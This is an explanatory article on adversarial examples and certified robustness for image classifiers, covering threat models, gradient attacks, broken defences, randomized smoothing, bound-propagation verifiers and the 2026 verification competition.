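# Certified adversarial robustness and the attacks that fall outside its threat model

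## What are adversarial examples and threat models?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, the attacker alters a photograph with a pattern too faint for people to notice, and an image classifier (a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) switches from the right label to a wrong one. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences since 2013, and other researchers have broken many of them. One response is certified robustness, which relies on a proof, called a robustness certificate, that the classifier's label for a given image stays the same under every change of a stated kind and size. The proof does not cover other changes, and an attacker may have no reason to avoid them.

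### Images, labels and distances

A computer represents a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Such a list is a vector, and a classifier is a function f that assigns one of k labels to a vector x of m pixel values. The last step of a neural network gives each label a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, and f(x) is the label with the highest score.

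Most experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST holds 70,000 handwritten digits of 28×28 greyscale pixels, so each image is a vector of 784 values. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels (3,072 values) in ten classes such as truck and aeroplane. ImageNet holds larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes, and is much harder to classify.

To say how far an altered image x′ lies from the original x, researchers take the difference δ = x′ − x and measure its size with an ℓp norm. Three are common. The ℓ0 norm counts the values that changed, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length (square the changes, add them up, take the square root), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Here are two changes to an image of only four pixels:

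| Change δ | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The second change is larger than the first in ℓ0 but smaller in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner (2016) define all three distances in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and say that none perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a given distance, the radius, of a given input. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so every value can move by up to eight steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another common choice is 0.5 in ℓ2. Neither ball contains the other. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, which is far outside the ℓ2 ball, while moving one value by 0.4 stays inside the ℓ2 ball but leaves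 the ℓ∞ ball. A guarantee for one norm therefore does not carry over to another at the radii people use.

### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r, in ℓ2 norm, that made f(x + r) = l while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found a very small one for every image they tried, on every network. The ImageNet classifier AlexNet labelled every photograph in one set correctly, but labelled every altered copy "ostrich". Random noise is much less effective. On MNIST, the network still got 51% of digits right after the team added noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. It got none of the adversarial digits right, though their distortion was about a sixteenth as large.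 Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images.

All of these were tiny alterations of images that the classifier had labeled correctly, and much of the later literature defined adversarial examples this way. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), still uses roughly this narrow definition, in which an adversarial example resembles an original sample by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction.

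Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" while co-writing the 2013 paper, later preferred a broader definition. In Goodfellow (2018), *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake, and it need not be close to another image. He gives the example of a phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag, a setting he chose because it was strange. The only tag a state-of-the-art vision model gave it was "material". Under this definition, a mistake is a departure from the correct answer rather than from human perception, since people fall for illusions too. An input counts as an adversarial example even if it fails to cause a mistake, so it is meaningful to measure a model's error rate on adversarial examples.

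The difference matters for certificates because a certificate usually covers small changes to one particular image, which is the narrow sense. A classifier could have strong certificates for every image in its test set and still misclassify the apple.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Without one, the claim that a classifier is "robust" has no definite meaning.

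The attacker's goal may be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the model must output a specific one. Goodfellow illustrates the difference with face recognition at the door of a secure building, where an intruder needs to be mistaken for someone with access, not just for any other person.

Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows. At one extreme are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its learned parameters. At the other are black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Definitions of "black-box" vary considerably, and NIST places a range of gray-box cases between the two extremes. Work on defences mostly assumes a white-box attacker in order to test against the worst case. This assumption is more realistic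 than it may appear, because adversarial examples transfer between models. An attacker can train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and submit the resulting examples to the real target.

The action space defines which inputs the attacker may submit. In most research the attacker receives a correctly labelled test image and may move it anywhere within a norm ball. Keeping the ball small helps with labelling, whether or not it makes the attack stealthy. Paying people to label every image an attack produces is impractical, but if the ball is small enough, the altered image can keep the original's label. Goodfellow calls this setup a toy game that is good for basic research. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that defence papers motivated by security have mostly studied such games without a specific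 security concern behind them.

Who moves first also matters. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can train on its output and will usually win. White-box research assumes the harder case, in which the defender publishes a model and the attacker then designs an attack for it.

### Attack as optimisation

Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is small when the network gives the correct label y of image x a high score. An attacker can run the same machinery backwards, holding the parameters fixed and changing the image to make the loss large:

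$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here ε is the radius of the norm ball. (A targeted attacker instead minimises the loss for the label they want.) The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step: it moves every value by ε in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α,

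$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where Π brings the image back into the ball after each step. In the ℓ∞ case that only means clipping any value that has strayed more than ε from where it began.

PGD is also the engine of the most durable defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as choosing parameters that minimise the worst-case loss:

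$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Adversarial training puts this into practice. At each step, the trainer runs PGD on the current images and updates the network on the attacked versions instead of the originals. The resulting networks were 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks tested.

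This is not a guarantee, because PGD finds only a local maximum of the loss. If it found the exact inner maximum, a small loss would rule out a successful attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the local maxima all had similar loss values, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. This is good evidence, but they acknowledged that it does not exclude an isolated higher maximum somewhere in the ball.

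### Defences that passed their own tests

A defense that does well against known attacks may still fail against new ones. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, reportedly cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed three new attacks, one for each common norm, that succeeded against it on 100% of images.

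Some researchers then tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such detectors and defeated them all. On MNIST, one detector caught 98.5% of attacks designed without knowledge of it. When the attacker targeted both the detector and the classifier, the attack always succeeded, and the average ℓ2 change it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

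The most quoted episode came a year later, when *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences newly accepted at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but the attacker had no usable gradient for finding them. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within the threat model set in each defence's own paper.

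One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they considered an attack over more of the random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Another defence replaced each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones, a step that has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues kept this step in the forward pass but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Their attack cut accuracy from a claimed 80% to 30%, which was lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Adversarial training remained effective against their attacks, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

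Defenders acting in good faith could still fail, because an attacker has to find only one method that works, whereas a defender has to rule out all of them, including those nobody has invented. The cycle has continued since. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and tests whether AI agents can break others. The best single agent succeeded against 21% of 51 real implementations. The conference version of the paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports 37% for a group of agents.

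### Tested robustness and proved robustness

Empirical robustness is a model's accuracy against the attacks tried so far. It is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a better attack could lower it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests submitted models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and records any lower score that another attack achieves. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ radius 8/255, an ordinarily trained network classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0.0% under attack. The leading model in April 2026 scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. The second-place model would have ranked first with its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its design lowered that to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists it as the most robust model, using the old score. Extra attack runs lowered the score of another model, further down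 the RobustBench table, from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Checking every possible perturbation is infeasible. Each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can move up to eight steps up or down, so the ball around a single image can contain 17 to the power 3,072 distinct images, a number with 3,780 digits. A certificate covers the whole ball at once. It establishes that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ up to the stated radius, either exactly or with a small stated probability of error, so it also covers attacks within that radius that do not yet exist. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate at that radius. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and empirical robustness, which is an upper bound.

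RobustBench lists one model with both numbers, a small five-layer network from 2020. Its provable accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point, and no future attack within the ball can push it below 32.24%. For the model at the top of the table, RobustBench lists only an upper bound of 73.71%. But making the small network provably robust greatly reduced its accuracy on unaltered images, which is only 44.73%. Adversarial training also reduces ordinary accuracy. Across the 184 adversarially trained models that Bunzel could match with undefended networks of the same or similar design, the average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the norm.

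## How does randomized smoothing certify a prediction?

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the label with the most votes. A small change to the image shifts the vote only slightly, so a large enough majority guarantees that no small change can overturn it. The method treats the network as a black box, which avoids having to bound how every allowed change to the image could spread through the layers. For large networks, computing those bounds takes too much computation or gives results that are too imprecise.

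### The smoothed classifier

Let f be the original network, or base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\left(f(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here η is Gaussian noise, independent for each pixel value, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. So g(x) is the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x. Two earlier teams had proved guarantees for this construction, but their radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact one. Suppose f gives the top label to noisy copies of x with probability p_A, and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then g gives the same label to every image whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

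$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33.

Implementations usually assume the worst about the runner-up and set p_B = 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

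With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, this gives R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The simple form certifies a smaller radius than the full formula when the remaining votes are split among many labels. If the top label gets 45% and no other label gets more than 10%, the full formula certifies a radius of 0.58σ, while the simple one certifies nothing because no label has a majority.

An ℓ2 change of length 1 can move one pixel value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by about 8 of the 255 brightness steps each. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, its typical length on a CIFAR-10 image is about 28.

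### Why the guarantee holds

In the example, f gives label A to 90% of the noisy copies of x. Nothing else is known about f, so for a given change δ, the proof has to allow for the worst f that fits this fact. That f gives another label to 10% of the noisy copies of x, chosen to make label A as rare as possible among the noisy copies of x + δ.

The noisy copies of x + δ follow the same bell-shaped distribution as before, shifted by δ. The further a noisy image lies in the direction of δ, the more the shift raises its probability. The most damaging choice is therefore to mislabel everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. (This is essentially the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.)

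Only the distance along δ now matters, so the problem has one dimension. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. After the image moves towards it by ‖δ‖, the share of votes for A is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a change of length 0.3 could at worst cut the vote for A from 90% to 75%, and a change of length 0.64 could cut it to 50%.

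R is the largest radius that can be certified without more information about f. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any δ longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares would make g change its label at x + δ. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks of any size and design.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman et al., 2019) derives the same radius differently. Perturbing the image changes Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. A keeps its majority until Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls to zero, which takes a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

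### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues it runs as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. The copies have to be fresh, because a sample that has just been used to pick a winner tends to overstate the winner's share.
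3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, a number that exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

About 90,300 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of 0.9, which yields the radius of 0.64 in the example. The same share of 1,000 votes would lower the bound to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.56. The certificate is probabilistic because each run has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning a radius that is too large. Over a test set of 10,000 images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average.

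The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if all n votes agree, we can conclude only that p_A is at least α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this bound is 0.99993, so no image can get a radius above about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is. The limit grows very slowly with n, and a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and certifying an ImageNet photograph took 110. Prediction alone usually needs only 100 votes, which take 0.15 seconds. But the certificate covers the ideal vote over all possible noise, and a sample of 100 votes can be too close to determine the label. An attacker may be able to stay within the certified radius and bring the vote so near a tie that the system keeps abstaining.

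The certificate also guarantees only that the predicted label stays the same. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a misclassified image can receive a certificate too.

### Classifying noisy images

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if f recognises images under heavy noise, and ordinary networks do not. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks at σ = 0.5. Smoothing certified 0.8% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 with a normally trained network and 41.4% with one trained on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images for this reason. Salman and colleagues added adversarial training against attacks on the smoothed classifier.

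Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier alone and cleans the noisy copies first. The base classifier f is then a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier, which the theorem allows. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, saw that a suitable denoiser already existed in diffusion models, the image generators that learn to remove Gaussian noise from pictures. During training, such a model sees images of the form

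$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

with more noise at each later step t. (These α_t have nothing to do with the error rate α.) To match the noise of randomized smoothing, one picks the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ², multiplies the noisy copy by √α_t, and asks the diffusion model for its estimate of the clean image. With public models and no retraining, this certified 71.1% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, when the best earlier figure was 57%.

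A diffusion model normally removes noise over hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues got better accuracy from a single step. They attribute this to the little fresh noise that each further step adds, which destroys information about the original. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, also found that extra steps alone reduced accuracy. They improved accuracy by denoising each noisy copy 40 times, in ten steps each time, and taking a majority vote over the 40 results. This takes 400 denoising steps per noisy copy instead of one.

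The two tables give certified accuracy by ℓ2 radius, in per cent. The first is for ImageNet:

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, noise training | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Carlini and colleagues, one-step denoising | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues, repeated denoising | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |

The second is for CIFAR-10:

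| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, noise training | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Carlini and colleagues, denoising and fine-tuning | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| Xiao and colleagues, repeated denoising | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |

Part of the progress comes from better classifiers, since both denoising methods use networks pretrained on a much larger image collection. The gap between the two methods is also smaller than it appears in the ImageNet table. When Xiao and colleagues reran the one-step method, it certified 74.0% at radius 0.5 and 59.8% at radius 1.0.

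### Choosing the noise level

Each figure in those tables is the best over several values of σ, so a row mixes different classifiers. Anyone deploying a system has to choose one. More noise raises the radius for a given vote share, but it also hides the content of the image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give CIFAR-10 figures for the one-step denoising method at three noise levels, with 10,000 votes per image (radius 0 means accuracy on unaltered images):

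| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

The zeros come from the cap on the radius. With 10,000 votes the cap is about 3.2σ, or 0.8 at the lowest noise level and 1.6 at the middle one.

The best σ varies from image to image, but the proof as it stands does not cover a σ chosen by a network, because x and x + δ might then get different amounts of noise. Sun and colleagues prove, using the argument about rates of change, that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. To ensure that it is, they use a second smoothed classifier, whose "labels" are noise levels, to pick σ for the image and certify that this choice stays the same within some radius. The main classifier then certifies the label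 using that σ, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. Certification takes about 60% longer than with ordinary smoothing.

Dual smoothing's gains are modest. It certifies 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, a 15.6% relative improvement over the previous method with variable noise, but a fixed noise level of σ = 0.5 certifies 49.5%. On ImageNet, dual smoothing certifies slightly fewer images than fixed σ = 0.5 at every radius up to 1.5, but it still certifies 17.0% at radius 2.0, where fixed σ = 0.5 certifies none. Fixed σ = 1.0 certifies 24.0% at that radius, but it classifies only 56.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 74.0% for dual smoothing.

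The amount of noise can also differ between pixels, as in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025). This stretches the certified region along the noisier pixels, and the least noisy pixel determines the radius of the largest ball inside it.

### Shortcuts and their effect on the proof

Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with 100,000 votes each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). To reduce the computation, the paper proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares and calibrating its predictions on held-out images, so that the resulting radii are valid with high probability. Calibration like this usually assumes that new images resemble the held-out ones, which may not be true of an attacker's images.

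The Laplace-Bridged Smoothing of Lin and colleagues replaces almost all of the sampling with a formula. It treats the network's features as a linear function of the noise near x, derives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the scores, and approximates this in turn with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. It then draws the votes from the Dirichlet distribution. The confidence bound accounts for the randomness of these draws but not for the error in the two approximations, so the method estimates the certified radius without proving it. The paper bounds the error of the second approximation, but only up to an unspecified constant and for small score variance, and the radius calculation does not include this bound.

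The reported figures suggest that the estimate can be badly wrong. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, the method counts 81.1% of images as certified at radius 0.5, compared with 0.8% for real sampling. Even at radius 0, it estimates a majority for the correct label on 85.4% of images, while real sampling finds one on only 8.4%, so for most images the estimated majority is absent from the actual votes.

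A subtler mistake is to discard some noisy copies before counting votes, such as those the network is unsure about. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows why this can break the proof. If the filter discards nine copies in ten and a label wins 90% of the rest, that label has won only 9% of all the copies. The usual formula also ignores that the share of copies kept can change as the image changes. In the paper's simplest example, the formula certifies a radius of 0.19, although the label changes at a distance of 0.1. One remedy is to include the discarded copies in the total when computing vote shares, which gives a radius of exactly 0.1 in this example.

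### Why smoothing is weak against ℓ∞ changes

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 ball, while many attacks and benchmarks use ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ change of size r can have an ℓ2 length of up to r√d, where d is the number of pixel values, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet photographs of 224×224 pixels. On those ImageNet photographs, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about a third of one brightness step.

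The conversion can still be useful at small radii. Salman and colleagues used it to certify 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, more than the best deterministic methods they compared against. Certifying at the usual benchmark radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The one-step denoising method with σ = 1.0 certifies only 7.3% of images at 1.75, whereas the small provably robust network on RobustBench reaches 32.24% at 8/255. Smoothed classifiers trained for large radii would narrow that gap.

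The obvious remedy is a different kind of noise. It works for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes: Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, got better ℓ1 certificates from uniform noise than earlier work had from Laplace noise. (Smoothing over random rotations can likewise certify against rotations.) For ℓ∞, three teams proved in 2020 that changing the noise cannot help much:

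- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, show that any noise which guarantees a given ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier must have a variance that grows in proportion to d, for at least 99% of the pixel values. Since brightness has a fixed range, they expect the noise eventually to drown the image.
- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, show that for a broad class of noise distributions, acting independently on each pixel value, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.
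- Yang and colleagues prove the most general limit. It holds for every noise distribution, even one that varies with the image, provided that the certificate uses only the label probabilities under noise.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable under heavier noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. The tolerable σ may therefore also grow with image size. If it grew in proportion to image width, it would cancel the growth of √d, and the ℓ∞ radius would stay constant. In practice, most experiments use σ between 0.25 and 1.0 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

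Yang and colleagues' limit also doesn't rule out certificates that use more information about the base classifier. One proposal is double sampling, which collects votes under a second noise distribution as well as the first. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists it as a possible solution to the dimension problem.

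## How do deterministic methods certify a prediction?

Deterministic methods use the network's weights to calculate how much its scores can change, instead of sampling its outputs. If the predicted label's score provably stays above every other score throughout the norm ball, the label cannot change. Such a certificate cannot be wrong unless the software has bugs or rounding errors. The calculation is difficult because it must track every allowed input change through every layer.

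Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, which alternate between weighted sums and the function relu(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here is one small enough to check by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The label is A when f is positive and B when f is negative. At x = (1, 0.5), f is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the label is A. As long as x₁ is positive, f has the same sign as x₂, so the attacker has to lower x₂ by 0.5 to reach the boundary. The true ℓ∞ radius is therefore 0.5, though nobody could find it by inspection for a real network.

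### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each number in the network with a range. At ℓ∞ radius 0.2, x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Their sum then lies between 1.1 and 1.9, and their difference between 0.1 and 0.9. Both ranges are positive, so relu leaves them unchanged. Therefore f is at least 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, which certifies the label.

At radius 0.3 the sum lies between 0.9 and 2.1. The difference lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so its relu lies between 0 and 1.1. The lower bound on f is now 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so the method can't certify the prediction, although the true minimum is 0.4. The bound is too low because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. The sum is 0.9 only if x₁ = 0.7, and the difference is 1.1 only if x₁ = 1.3. In a deep network, the gap between the bound and the true minimum grows from layer to layer.

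A verification method is sound if every certificate it issues is true. It is complete if it also certifies every prediction that is constant throughout the ball. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, and in this example they certify the prediction only up to a radius of 0.25, half the true one. They are fast, requiring about as much computation as running the network twice. With more than two labels, the method bounds the difference between the predicted label's score and each other label's score.

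### Linear relaxations

CROWN, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, keeps track of how the quantities inside the network depend on the inputs. It encloses each relu between two straight lines and then expresses the bound on f as a linear function of the input. At radius 0.3 the sum x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so only the difference z = x₁ − x₂ needs attention. Between −0.1 and 1.1, relu never rises above the line that joins its two end points:

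$$\mathrm{relu}(z) \le \tfrac{1.1}{1.2}\,(z + 0.1)$$

Substituting this into f gives

$$f \ge 0.083\,x_1 + 1.917\,x_2 - 0.092$$

Most of x₁ has cancelled out, which interval arithmetic does not account for. The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.35. CROWN therefore certifies the label, with a bound close to the true minimum of 0.4.

In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution backwards, one layer at a time, until only the input is left. Some steps need a line below relu instead of above it, and any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 works. A refinement, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the best final bound. The method is still incomplete. At radius 0.45 in the example, its lower bound is −0.1, while the true minimum is 0.1.

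### Branch and bound

The remaining error comes from one relu whose input may be positive or negative. A complete verifier splits the problem there. At radius 0.45:

- If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, f equals 2x₂, which is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ − x₂ is negative, f equals x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6.

Both bounds are positive, so the label is certified. At radius 0.55, the first case gives a bound of −0.1, and the point (1, −0.05) reaches it. That point is an adversarial example, so the verifier can report that no certificate exists at this radius.

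With n undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. In practice, verifiers use branch and bound, which computes a quick bound for each case, drops the case if the bound is positive, and splits it further if not. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, runs this search on a graphics card, and its β part adds the conditions of each split to the linear bounds.

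### The 2026 verification competition

An annual competition tests such tools on shared problems, each consisting of a network, a set of inputs, a property to prove and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 settled.

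That 94% includes many small networks, such as an aircraft collision-avoidance system with only five inputs. On image classifiers, the leading tool settled 80% of the problems for CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and 61.5% of those for two vision transformers. The transformers had fewer than 77,000 parameters each, and the radius was only 1/255. But size alone is not always the obstacle. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters. Some of those problems allowed changes to a single pixel, and others allowed changes to all 150,528 input values.

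Even when a method is sound on paper, the software that implements it can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, even though a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. NeuralSAT had 94 such answers and α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

Some errors may also go unnoticed. ACT, which finished tenth overall, was credited with proving all 200 of the transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's higher score could therefore reflect either a better method or a bug. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that another program can check.

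### Certified training

Verifiers do badly on networks that were not trained for verification. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tested α,β-CROWN on adversarially trained networks. One of them was 72.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at radius 2/255, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The same happened with the team's other adversarially trained networks. Ten images is a small sample, but the result suggests that a network's accuracy under attack can be much higher than the accuracy a verifier can certify.

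Certified training addresses this by making the bound itself part of the loss. The loss that PGD finds during adversarial training can fall short of the true worst case. IBP instead gives the worst score differences that its intervals allow, and the loss computed from them is never too low:

$$L_{\mathrm{PGD}} \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

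Minimising the upper bound pushes the network towards weights for which the intervals stay narrow. It also restricts the network severely, which costs ordinary accuracy. Tighter bounds would seem the obvious remedy, but in practice they usually train worse networks than plain intervals do. One explanation is that they make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the last step. (Networks trained this way are also among the targets of attacks that obtain certificates for wrong labels.)

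Recent methods mix the two sides of the inequality. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average,

$$(1-w)\,L_{\mathrm{PGD}} + w\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

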